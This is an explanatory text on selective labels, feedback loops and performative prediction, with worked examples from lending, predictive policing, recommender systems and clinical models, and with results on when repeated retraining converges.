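| All | 1,000 | 500 | 150 | 25 |

The lender's data contains 500 loans, 25 of which defaulted, for a default rate of 5%. But the true default rate for applicants with this record is 15%. Job stability is the unrecorded cause U because it affects both approval and default.

Reweighting the data cannot fix this. It gives more weight to kinds of applicants who are rare among the approved. Here every applicant has the same recorded features, so every loan gets the same weight and the weighted default rate is still 5%.

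The formula with C can correct the default rate only if the officer recorded who had a stable job and lent to some applicants in each group. Suppose a less strict officer approved 90% of the stable applicants and 10% of the others. That officer's loans would have an average default rate of 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7%. If job stability was recorded, the lender could calculate a rate for each group and weight it by the group's share of applicants, which gives 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 25% = 15%. The strict officer never lent to anyone with an unstable job, so even with job stability recorded, the lender would have no data from which to calculate the 25%.

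### Why every kind of case needs a chance of selection

The strict officer's data fails a second condition, positivity, which requires P(S=1|X=x) to be greater than zero for every kind of case x that the model will be used on (or for every combination of x and c, if the correction uses C). Independence alone is not enough, because knowing that selected and unselected cases of the same kind are alike does not help if no cases of that kind were selected.

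In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that positivity is rarely a reasonable assumption when labels depend on human decisions. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants charged with murder may be ineligible for release before trial. A model trained on released defendants will still produce a risk score for a murder defendant, but only by extrapolating from people charged with other crimes. Even without a formal rule, a certain kind of case will have no labels if every expert finds it easy and makes the decision that hides the outcome.

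Independence and positivity are hard to satisfy together. If staff follow a strict rule that uses only recorded features, independence holds, but positivity fails because the rule always selects some kinds of case and never selects others. If people with identical records get different decisions, positivity holds for them, but something outside the record must have made the difference. Independence still holds if that was chance, such as which judge was on duty, but not if it was something like job stability, which also affects the outcome.

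Estimates for a group are also imprecise when its members have a very small probability of being labeled. If doctors test only 1% of patients with mild symptoms, 1,000 such patients provide about 10 labels. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) therefore obtains exact answers by assuming both independence and strict overlap, which keeps the probabilities away from zero. If the decision-maker uses unrecorded information, it gives only a range of possible answers.

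### Why a held-out test set hides the error

Suppose the lender trains a model on 400 of its 500 loans and tests it on the other 100. The model predicts a default rate of 5%, and about 5 of the 100 borrowers default, so it looks accurate. The test cannot reveal the error because the officer selected the test cases the same way as the training cases.

The prediction is correct for people the officer would approve. If the officer keeps screening applicants, the lender may never notice a problem. But if the lender replaces the officer with the model and approves all 1,000 applicants, it will expect 50 defaults and get 150.

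In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting this problem as a consultant to a small-loans company. If a model would reject someone whom an officer approved, the repayment record shows whether that person defaulted. If the model would approve someone whom the officer rejected, there is no repayment record because no loan was made. Past data can therefore show where a model is too strict but not where it is too lenient. In the example, the 500 rejected applicants might all have repaid or all have defaulted, so without further assumptions the lender knows only that between 2.5% and 52.5% of the 1,000 applicants would default.

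A fairness test can fail completely when it uses only the cases that were selected. One common standard, equality of opportunity, requires a lender to approve the same share of creditworthy applicants in every group. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that the gap between groups is always zero when the lender measures it on approved applicants alone. Every group in that sample has a 100% approval rate, however unfairly the lender treated the applicants it rejected.

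De-Arteaga and colleagues used reports to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to demonstrate the problem. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and the county predicts whether authorities will remove the child from home within two years. In a partly artificial version of the data, workers dismissed every report whose predicted chance of investigation was 90% or less, and were always right to do so. A model trained only on investigated reports showed no problems when tested on held-out investigated reports. When the test also included reports that workers would almost certainly dismiss, the model did very poorly at the strictest thresholds, which flag only the reports it ranks as riskiest. With the real decisions, adding such reports made no difference to overall performance, probably because there were few of them.

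Some test cases can never have true labels. If doctors withdraw life support from a comatose patient, nobody can find out whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) therefore evaluates models separately on patients with uncertain outcomes, using experts' guesses about what would have happened.

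The hidden error can be small. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) studied 595,186 New York City bail cases. They trained a model on released defendants and compared its recommendations for white and Black defendants who were equally likely to miss court or be rearrested. They estimated how detained defendants would have behaved by using the large differences between judges' release rates. The model recommended release for white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for Black defendants. An estimate from released defendants alone was only 1.2 points lower. The difference may be small because judges had released 73% of defendants, so most of the labels were available. Arnold and colleagues (2025) still made their predictions more accurate by correcting for the missing outcomes, as they report in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms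 in Selected Data*.

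## How a model's decisions change the data it later learns from

In the lending example, a loan officer's decisions determined which outcomes the lender could see. If a model makes those decisions and the lender retrains it on the loans it approved, the model's errors affect the data that might have corrected them. This can happen whenever an organisation acts on a model's outputs and then uses the results for training or testing.

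### What a model's output can change

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* reviews 24 papers on feedback loops and sorts the loops by what the model's decisions change (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023).

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses or applies to the system | People whose accents a voice assistant misunderstands stop using it |
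| Model | Whose outcome enters the data (selective labels) | A lender sees repayment only on loans it approved |
| Feature | What the record contains | A borrower who repays gets a higher credit score |
| Individual | The person | News recommendations change a reader's opinions |
| Outcome | What happens next | A high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default |

A single lending model can start all five loops. A higher interest rate makes default more likely even if no one retrains the model, but it creates a loop only if the lender later uses those defaults to train or test a model.

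People may also deliberately change their behaviour to get a better decision, which Pagan and colleagues call an adversarial loop. A loan applicant might open several lines of credit to look like a safer borrower, which changes the record but not the applicant's ability to repay. A student who studies harder to meet a college's published requirements changes their actual ability as well as their record.

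Feedback loops cause the same types of shift as outside events do. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two medical examples. A triage model that affects which patients arrive causes covariate shift, because the mix of patients changes but their symptoms still indicate the same conditions. A model that predicts hospital readmission can cause concept shift if its warnings lead to preventive care, because patients with the same record then become less likely to return.

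### Patrols that follow their own records

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where to send patrols. Some of those records come from residents' reports and others from officers on patrol, who can discover crimes only in the places they visit.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two areas, A and B. Each ball represents a recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The aim is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

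Suppose the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. The right share of patrols for A is then 10/21, or 47.6%. Let λ_A and λ_B be the two crime rates, and let p be the share of balls that are red, which is also the chance that the officer visits A. The probability that the next new ball is red is

p λ_A / (p λ_A + (1 − p) λ_B).

If half the balls are red, a new ball has a 47.6% chance of being red, which matches A's share of crime. But as the new balls lower the proportion of red balls, the officer also visits A less often. By the time 47.6% of all balls are red, only 45.2% of new ones are. A's lower crime rate therefore reduces its share of new balls twice, because the officer finds slightly less crime per visit to A and also makes fewer visits there.

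Red balls are always a smaller share of the new balls than of the balls already in the urn, so A's share tends to keep falling. Ensign and colleagues proved that it approaches zero with probability 1. In the long run, almost every patrol goes to B, even though B has only slightly more crime.

The urn fails even if both areas have the same crime rate. A's long-run share of patrols is then random, and its distribution depends on how many red and black balls the urn starts with. If it starts with one of each, every long-run split of patrols between the two areas is equally likely.

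When the rates are as close as 10% and 11%, the shares can change very slowly. Without random variation, an urn that starts with equal numbers of red and black balls would need about 86 times its starting number of black balls before A's share fell to 40%. The change is faster if crime rates differ more or old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated both conditions using estimates of drug use in the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded drug crime. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Within 1,000 simulated days, patrols converged on one area, although its correct share was only 56.7%.

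### What reported crime changes

Residents' reports weaken the loop because they come from both areas every day, wherever the officer goes. Let w be the weight that the data gives to reported crime, with the remaining 1 − w given to discovered crime. If residents report crime at the true rates, A's share settles where

p = [(1 − w) p λ_A + w λ_A] / [(1 − w)(p λ_A + (1 − p) λ_B) + w(λ_A + λ_B)].

With rates of 10% and 11%, the equation gives these results:

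| Weight on reported crime | Long-run share of patrols sent to A |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 100% | 47.6% (correct) |

Even a small weight on reported crime keeps patrols from abandoning A. With equal weights, the error is only about one percentage point, but it is larger when crime rates differ more. For the two Oakland areas, equal weights would send about 60% of patrols to the first area instead of 56.7%.

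These figures hold only if residents of both areas report crime equally often. Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and by type of crime. If residents of A report a smaller share of the crimes they see, giving reports more weight would weaken the loop, but A would still get too few patrols.

### How filtering the records corrects the urn

If officers make 90% of their visits to area A and the rest to area B, they will discover nine times as many crimes in A, even if the crime rates are equal. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding some discovered crimes before they reach the model. If p is the share of visits that go to A, they keep each crime discovered in A with probability 1 − p and each crime discovered in B with probability p.

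The daily chance of adding a red ball is then p × λ_A × (1 − p), and that of adding a black ball is (1 − p) × λ_B × p. Both contain the factor p(1 − p), so red and black balls are added in the ratio λ_A to λ_B, here 10 to 11, and A's share settles at the correct 47.6%. The filter applies only to discovered crimes, because residents' reports do not depend on where officers go. The filter is closely related to inverse propensity weighting, which gives more weight to cases that were less likely to be observed.

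A police department could use this filter without changing the software. Ensign and colleagues tried it in simulations with PredPol, a commercial system that assumes a crime, like an earthquake, makes others nearby more likely for a while. The share of patrols sent to each area varied wildly between simulated years without the filter, but stayed around the correct value with it, though still noisy.

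The correction assumes that officers who visit an area discover crime in proportion to how much there is. If they are more likely to record an offence in one area than in the other, the filtered data will still contain that bias.

In a 2016 study of Oakland, Kristian Lum and William Isaac used public health data to estimate where drug users lived, then ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug crime. One randomly chosen area had 7 recorded incidents and the area with the most had 609, although the estimated rate of drug use in the first was 64% of the rate in the second. The algorithm would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods. When Lum and Isaac simulated police finding more crime in the places it selected, the algorithm sent police back to those places more often.

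Lum worked at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), whose *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* states that this second result does not depend on the estimates of drug use, because even representative crime data becomes unrepresentative once the algorithm directs patrols. A simulation of Baltimore in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) also spread patrols more evenly on the first day than about a year later.

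The urn model and the Oakland simulation show that the loop can occur under stated assumptions, but neither measures how much it has affected patrols in cities that used the software. The Markup (2021), a news outlet that investigated PredPol, pointed out that the Oakland study "did not involve actual predictions". It also found that few independent evaluations of such software existed because the companies had not released their raw data.

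### Recommendations and the items nobody sees

Streaming services and online shops also learn from data that their own systems help create. Users can click only on what they see, so a recommender's training data covers mainly items that an earlier version showed them. Researchers call this exposure bias. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) points out that this bias makes a missing click ambiguous, since the user may have disliked the item or never seen it.

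Suppose 20% of listeners would play a new song if they saw it, and 10% would play an older one. A service shows each song to ten people and from then on recommends only the song with more plays. There is an 11% chance that none of the ten people shown the new song plays it. If that happens and the older song gets at least one play, the service will keep recommending the older song, and its estimate of that song's play rate will approach 10%. Its estimate for the new song will stay at zero because nobody sees that song again.

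If a music service underestimates how many people will play a new song, it shows the song to few people and collects little data that could correct the estimate, so the error tends to persist. The service tends to correct an overestimate, because it shows the song to more people and finds that few of them play it. Showing some items at random, a form of exploration, would give the underestimated song another chance. Without exploration, creators whose work gets early clicks gain more exposure, while newcomers struggle to get any.

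The loop can also change who uses the service. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users from two groups, one of which was more interested in the platform's content on average. Users who received no recommendations left, and the larger a group was, the more likely their replacements were to come from it. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group had shrunk from 504 users to 89, and it stayed near that size. The result depends partly on the assumption that new users resemble existing ones.

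Feedback can also reduce bias. In another version of the simulation, the platform at first underestimated one group's interest, but the group's clicks corrected the estimate.

Tests on fixed data cannot show which of these effects will occur. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) screened 347 records for *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* and found only 24 studies that tested a bias-reduction method over repeated retraining or with live users. They also cite simulations in which a method reduced bias at first but failed after more rounds.

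*Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation* (Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that has been tested both in simulation and with live users. The method aims to stop a model from learning patterns that exist only because of what an earlier system showed to whom. For instance, if that system showed videos with a certain label mostly to users who click often, the label will predict clicks even if nobody cares about it. The method penalises the model when its internal description of an item contains information about the user. The model still receives the user's features separately, so it can personalise its recommendations.

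The researchers first tested the new model on a public dataset of video recommendations with simulated clicks. They added a label that had no effect on clicks but was correlated with users' features in the training data. When they assigned the label at random in the test data, a standard model's AUC fell from 0.725 to 0.691, while the new model's fell only from 0.722 to 0.721.

Spotify then ran a randomised test with millions of users to compare the method with its existing model for personalised playlists. The two models had performed similarly on past data. Over two weeks of live use, the new one increased the number of tracks streamed by 0.75% and minutes played by 0.50%, and reduced skips by 0.61%. These gains are small but of the same order of magnitude as those from Spotify's previous rebuild of the system.

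The live test showed a difference that did not appear in scores on past data. The test did not show how much of the gain came from reducing exposure bias, and neither experiment tracked a model through repeated retraining.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

In medicine, a prediction can lead to treatment that prevents the predicted outcome. Researchers describe a model in this position as a "victim of its own success". *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns staff when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Staff respond with fluids and a steroid. If the treatment works, the patient's blood pressure never drops, and the warning looks like a false alarm.

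Suppose the model correctly predicts a 50% risk of low blood pressure for 100 patients and a 5% risk for another 100, and staff treat only the first group. Without treatment, 50 patients in the first group and 5 in the second would develop the condition. If treatment reduces the 50 to 20, the model seems to have greatly overestimated their risk. Its AUC also falls, from 0.78 to 0.67, even though the treatment prompted by its warnings protected 30 patients.

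Retraining could then remove the benefit. In the new data, only 20% of patients with the same warning signs develop low blood pressure, so a model that doesn't account for treatment will learn a risk of 20%. If staff receive an alert only when the risk is above 30%, the alerts will stop. Staff will no longer give the early treatment, and the share of these patients who develop low blood pressure will return to half. The signs are as informative as before, but the retrained model gives them too little weight. Retraining again on data from these untreated patients would bring the alerts back.

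When a model helps prevent the outcomes it predicts, hospitals may be unable to tell that success from a failing model. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, tracked a readmission model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from January 2018 to March 2022. In the last year, readmissions may have started to fall relative to the model's predictions. Either better care or less accurate predictions could explain this. Vanderbilt used the model to measure quality rather than to guide treatment, so the trend is not evidence of a feedback loop. However, the same two explanations would be possible for a model that did guide treatment.

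Balcarcel and colleagues suggest predicting what would happen to a patient under a specified treatment plan, such as the patient's risk if staff do not intervene. Early treatment would then no longer make warning signs look harmless. But to estimate such risks, developers need either data from randomised trials or detailed records of whatever influenced both doctors' treatment decisions and patients' outcomes.

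### Harmful predictions that come true

A model can also do harm while its accuracy appears to improve. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) give a hypothetical example in which a medical centre has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer to relieve symptoms. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for the patients with the longest predicted survival, using a model that bases its predictions on how fast the tumour is growing.

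In an invented example, a centre gives radiotherapy to 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Sixty of the first group and 40 of the second survive for six months. The model learns these rates correctly, and the centre stops treating patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 50%. But radiotherapy had no effect on survival in the slow-growing group and had doubled it in the fast-growing group, which the centre no longer treats.

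| | Survivors with slow-growing tumours | Survivors with fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours treated | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

The new rule causes 20 more patients to die within six months, and the model's AUC rises from 60% to 71%. With only two groups, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of deaths that were among patients with fast-growing ones. Both shares were 60% before the change. Afterwards they are 75% (60 out of 80) and 67% (80 out of 120). The model ranks patients better because the centre's new rule has lowered survival in the group that already had the worse outlook.

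van Amsterdam and colleagues proved when this happens in a simple setting. The model uses one feature with two values, doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. Under the new rule, treatment then changes for only one of the two groups. If the AUC rises, the difference between the groups' outcomes has grown, either because the group with the better outlook improved or because the other group got worse. Which of these happened depends on whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now.

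| Who receives treatment under the model | If doctors used to treat everyone, a higher AUC means | If doctors used to treat no one, a higher AUC means |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high predicted risk | Benefit | Harm |

A model's AUC can fall because the model helped patients. With the sepsis warning, staff began treating high-risk patients early, and the AUC fell because the treatment worked. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that such effects could help explain poor results like those from an early outside test of the Epic Sepsis Model, but this does not show that the model helped patients.

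Checking calibration, which means comparing predicted risks with observed rates, would reveal that something had changed. The cancer model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survived. The successful sepsis warning would also fail this check, so a failure does not show whether the model helped or harmed patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that if a model is well calibrated both before and after it starts to guide treatment, it has not changed either group's outcomes, which means that treatment either stayed the same or changed only where it made no difference.

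Retraining the cancer model would hide the harm again. The new version would learn that 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive, so its predictions would once more match the outcomes, and the centre would keep withholding the treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a similar cycle involving a machine that supplies oxygen to the blood when the lungs fail. In their illustration, a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for certain transplant patients. The hospital denies the machine to anyone below 10%, the patients die, and the retrained model lowers their predicted chance to 0%. Even if the machine later improved enough to save such patients, the hospital's data would not show it.

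Both cases are hypothetical, but doctors do use rules of this kind. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, which exist partly to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment doctors expect to be futile. The use of these scores does not show that they have caused harm. In the study's numerical experiments, which used no patient data, some harmful rules raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even though the treatment effects were not unusually large. The proofs do not cover models with many features, or hospitals where doctors had already treated some patients and not others.

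Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a model helps by randomly choosing which caregivers can use it and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Balcarcel and colleagues also support such trials but warn that they can take several years. By then, patients and treatments may have changed so much that the hospital has to update the model and test it again.

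## When repeated retraining settles and when it does not

In the medical examples above, the sepsis model's alerts stopped after one retraining and came back after the next, while the cancer model settled immediately on predictions that kept patients from a useful treatment. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of when retraining settles. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts.

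### The data as a function of the model

Let θ stand for the numbers that define a model, such as the weights it gives to income and age. Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of inputs and labels that results from deploying that model, and call D the distribution map. In ordinary training, D(θ) is the same for every θ. But a lender that changes its model may also change who applies, what their records contain and how many default.

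The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = expected loss of θ on D(θ).

A lender usually can't minimise this directly, because it has seen D(θ) only for the models it has deployed. Instead, it retrains. It collects data under the current model θₜ and picks the model that fits that data best:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest expected loss on D(θₜ).

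A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model, which means that no other model has a lower loss on that data. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that it would itself produce.

### A coin that responds to the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the chance of heads (Y = 1) depends on both X and the model:

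P(Y=1|X) = 1/2 + (μ + εθ)X.

The model predicts a chance of 1/2 + θX, and its loss is the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Suppose the effect that X would have without a model is μ = 0.1, and the strength of the model's influence is ε = 0.25.

Squared error is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability, so each retraining sets θₜ₊₁ = μ + εθₜ.

| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads when X = +1 | True chance after deployment | Performative risk |
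|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 50% | 60% | 0.2500 |
| First retraining | 0.1 | 60% | 62.5% | 0.2350 |
| Second retraining | 0.125 | 62.5% | 63.1% | 0.2328 |
| Third retraining | 0.131 | 63.1% | 63.3% | 0.2324 |
| Stable | 0.133 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.2322 |
| Optimal | 0.2 | 70% | 65% | 0.2300 |

Retraining approaches the solution of θ = μ + εθ, so the stable model is θ = μ/(1 − ε), or 0.133. The performative risk is 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.2.

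The optimal model's prediction is off by five percentage points, yet its loss is lower than the stable model's because exaggerating the effect of X makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), calls this steering, as opposed to learning, which means fitting the data as it is. Retraining would undo the steering. The data would show a 65% chance of heads, so the next θ would be 0.15, and further rounds would bring it back to 0.133.

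### Why retraining converges

Each retraining of the coin model removes three quarters of the remaining distance to the stable model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes. If two models differ by a distance d, the data distributions they produce differ by at most εd in earth mover's distance. This is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the share of cases moved multiplied by how far they move.

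The strong convexity γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards as θ changes. If the loss is nearly flat around its lowest point, a small change in the data can move that point a long way. The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss in θ can change when a data point changes by one unit.

If a lender retrains from two models a distance d apart, their data differ by at most εd, so the slopes of the two loss curves differ by at most βεd. If the curvature is at least γ, the lowest points of the curves, which are the retrained models, are at most βεd/γ apart. When εβ/γ is less than 1, retraining therefore brings the two models closer together, which is called a contraction. Retraining leaves a stable model unchanged, so it brings every other model closer to the stable one. After t rounds, the distance to the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)ᵗ times the original distance. In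 the coin example, only Y responds to the model, β and γ are both 2, and the ratio is 0.25.

The theorem measures how much a model changes by its parameters, which suits simple models. But two neural networks with very different parameters can make the same predictions, and people may respond only to the predictions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore defines the distribution map in terms of a model's predictions.

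Economists had already asked a similar question about forecasts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate the forecast. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. If both are percentages, the outcome can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%, so the two must be equal at some forecast. But this doesn't guarantee that repeated correction would find that forecast.

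### When the condition fails

Suppose every case has the outcome 1 + εθ, where θ is the model's prediction, and the loss is squared error. Then β equals γ, so the theorem requires ε to be below 1. Perdomo and colleagues use this example to show that the limit cannot be raised in general.

| ε | Stable prediction | Predictions after each retraining, starting from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, … |
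| 1 | None | 1, 2, 3, 4, … |
| 2 | −1 | 1, 3, 7, 15, … |

With ε = 2, a stable model exists, but retraining moves away from it.

Retraining may also never settle when decisions depend on a cutoff. Suppose a school helps students if their predicted chance of graduating is below 50%. In an extreme case, all students who get help graduate, no one else does, and the model makes the same prediction for everyone. If it predicts 0%, everyone gets help and graduates. The retrained model then predicts 100%, so nobody gets help and nobody graduates, and the next model predicts 0% again. No prediction is stable. No value of ε describes the response, because a tiny change in the prediction at the cutoff changes every outcome.

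Real effects are smaller, but *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin public schools that the likelihood of graduation jumps at such a cutoff. The paper also offers a way to reach a kind of stability. If the school retrains on all its data so far, instead of only the latest, its predictions run 0%, 100%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50%, 43% and so on towards 50%. The outcomes still alternate. But if the school chooses one of these models at random for each student, about half the students graduate, and no single prediction would do noticeably better than the mixture.

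Farina and Perdomo proved that this works for any distribution map, as long as the training method has low regret, meaning that its total loss over all rounds is not much higher than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. The mixture's average disadvantage then shrinks towards zero as rounds accumulate. Finding a single stable model can be computationally intractable when ε is above the limit. With a mixture, however, two students with identical records may receive different predictions.

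### Why the best model is hard to find

A lender can test whether its model is stable by retraining on current data and checking whether the model changes. Testing whether the model is optimal is harder, because the lender would have to compare it with every other model, each on the data it would itself produce (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*). Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce never contradicts them.

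In the coin example, moving θ by 0.05 in either direction from the stable value of 0.133 raises the expected loss on the stable model's data from 0.2322 to 0.2347. But if deployed, the model with the higher θ would have a loss of 0.2301, which is better than the stable model's, and the model with the lower θ would have a loss of 0.2368.

Only deployment reveals this difference. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) analyses a method that deploys two slightly different models, for instance to separate halves of the population, and then moves towards the better one. With the coin, each half would need several thousand cases to show the difference reliably. The comparison also assumes that each half responds only to its own model. A navigation app would violate this assumption, because all its users share the same roads.

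Small steps of this kind are sure to reach the optimum only if the performative risk has only one local minimum. Perdomo and colleagues showed that it may have more than one, even when the convergence condition holds. An organisation would then have to either try very different models on real people or simulate how people respond. Some of the models it tried might serve people badly, while the result of a simulation would depend on how accurate the simulation was.

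If people respond weakly to a model, searching for an optimal one may not be worth the effort. Perdomo and colleagues proved that a stable model is at most a distance of 2Lε/γ from an optimal one, where L is the most that the loss can change when a case changes by one unit.

### Stable predictions can harm people

Suppose a lender charges a low interest rate to a group of borrowers if it predicts that at most 10% of them will default, and a high rate otherwise. At the low rate, 8% default. At the high rate, payments are larger and 20% default. Both 8% and 20% are stable predictions. A lender that starts with a prediction of 15% will charge the high rate, observe 20% defaults and predict 20% from then on. Its records will match that prediction every year, but they won't show that 12 of every 100 borrowers default only because of the high rate.

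The optimal prediction here is 8%, because its expected squared error is 0.07, compared with 0.16 for the other. But optimality doesn't guarantee a good result for borrowers either. If the high rate caused 97% of them to default, the error would be only 0.03, and the model that caused those defaults would be optimal. Both concepts are defined by prediction error, so a lender that wants fewer defaults has to make that a separate goal. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) concludes that accurate predictions of social events are always possible, but often undesirable.

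### Drift from outside

The theory so far assumes that only the model changes the data. Lee and Zrnic add a part of the data that the model does not affect. If this part has distribution Pₜ in round t and makes up a share s of the data, then

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − s) D(θ) + s Pₜ.

The contraction ratio falls from εβ/γ to (1 − s)εβ/γ, so if half the data comes from outside the loop, retraining can tolerate twice the sensitivity. Suppose half the cases have the outcome 1 + 1.5θ and the other half have an average outcome of m, whatever the model predicts. The first half alone would make retraining diverge. With both halves, each retraining sets

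θₜ₊₁ = 0.5(1 + 1.5θₜ) + 0.5m = 0.5 + 0.5m + 0.75θₜ,

which converges to 2 + 2m if m stays constant.

The feedback amplifies changes in m, so a rise of 0.1 in m raises the stable prediction by 0.2. If m rises by 0.1 every round, the retrained model's prediction eventually stays 0.8 below the stable prediction. Lee and Zrnic proved a general version of this result, in which the distance the stable model moves over time limits the total excess loss from retraining.

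A simulation of the process used the credit records of 30,000 people. When the outside group changed at random each round, retraining did better if that group's share of the data shrank quickly. When the outside group stayed the same, retraining did better if its share remained large.

### What survives strong feedback

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) argues that real models often have a major influence on their data, and asks what retraining learns in that case. One of his examples is a video service that gives more prominence to videos with a higher predicted watch time. Suppose average watch time equals a video's quality plus b times the prediction. If b = 1.5, the condition for ordinary retraining to settle is not met.

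Hardt's remedy is to add a penalty of δ times the squared prediction to the loss, which divides every retrained prediction by 1 + δ. This weakens the feedback, although developers normally use such penalties to stop a model from fitting noise. Retraining then converges if b is between zero and 1 + δ. Suppose video A's quality is worth 2 minutes and video B's is worth 1, but the first model wrongly predicts 1 minute for A and 4 for B.

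| Retraining | A, no penalty | B, no penalty | A, δ = 1 | B, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 11.5 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 18.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 28.4 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Long run | No limit | No limit | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Without the penalty, the predictions grow without limit and B's undeserved lead keeps growing. With the penalty, A overtakes B on the fourth retraining, and the long-run predictions have the same 2-to-1 ratio as the videos' quality. The predicted values are still wrong, because people would actually watch A for 8 minutes and B for 4.

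A service that needs only a ranking could instead rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size after each retraining. Hardt proved that this recovers the ranking for any positive b, except from one exactly opposite starting point, although it takes longer when the feedback is stronger.

The correct ranking depends on prominence affecting every video equally. If b were 1.8 for B and still 1.5 for A, the penalised predictions would settle at 5 for B and 4 for A, which is the wrong order. Hardt also shows that three successive models are enough to calculate b and each video's quality, provided nothing else changes in the meantime.

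### Retraining on accepted applicants only

All these results assume that the organisation sees every outcome. But a lender sees repayment only for the applicants it accepts. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that these missing outcomes can make retraining fail even if applicants don't respond to the model.

In their example, 10% of applicants have the feature X = +1, the other 90% have X = −1, and everyone would repay. The model gives each applicant a score of θX, where the single weight θ can range from zero to some maximum, and the lender accepts anyone whose score is at least zero. If the lender could see all outcomes, retraining would choose θ = 0 and the lender would accept everyone. But if the lender starts with any θ above zero, it accepts only the 10%. They all repay, so retraining raises θ to its maximum, the value furthest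 from the right one, and settles there. The lender goes on rejecting the other 90%.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a cautious version of retraining. For each rejected applicant, the lender estimates a range of possible repayment rates from similar applicants it has accepted, then trains against an upper bound on the loss within that range. They prove that if retraining with full data would converge to a stable model, the cautious version stays within a limited distance of that model. The distance shrinks as the lender rejects fewer people or narrows the ranges. They do not prove that the cautious version converges.

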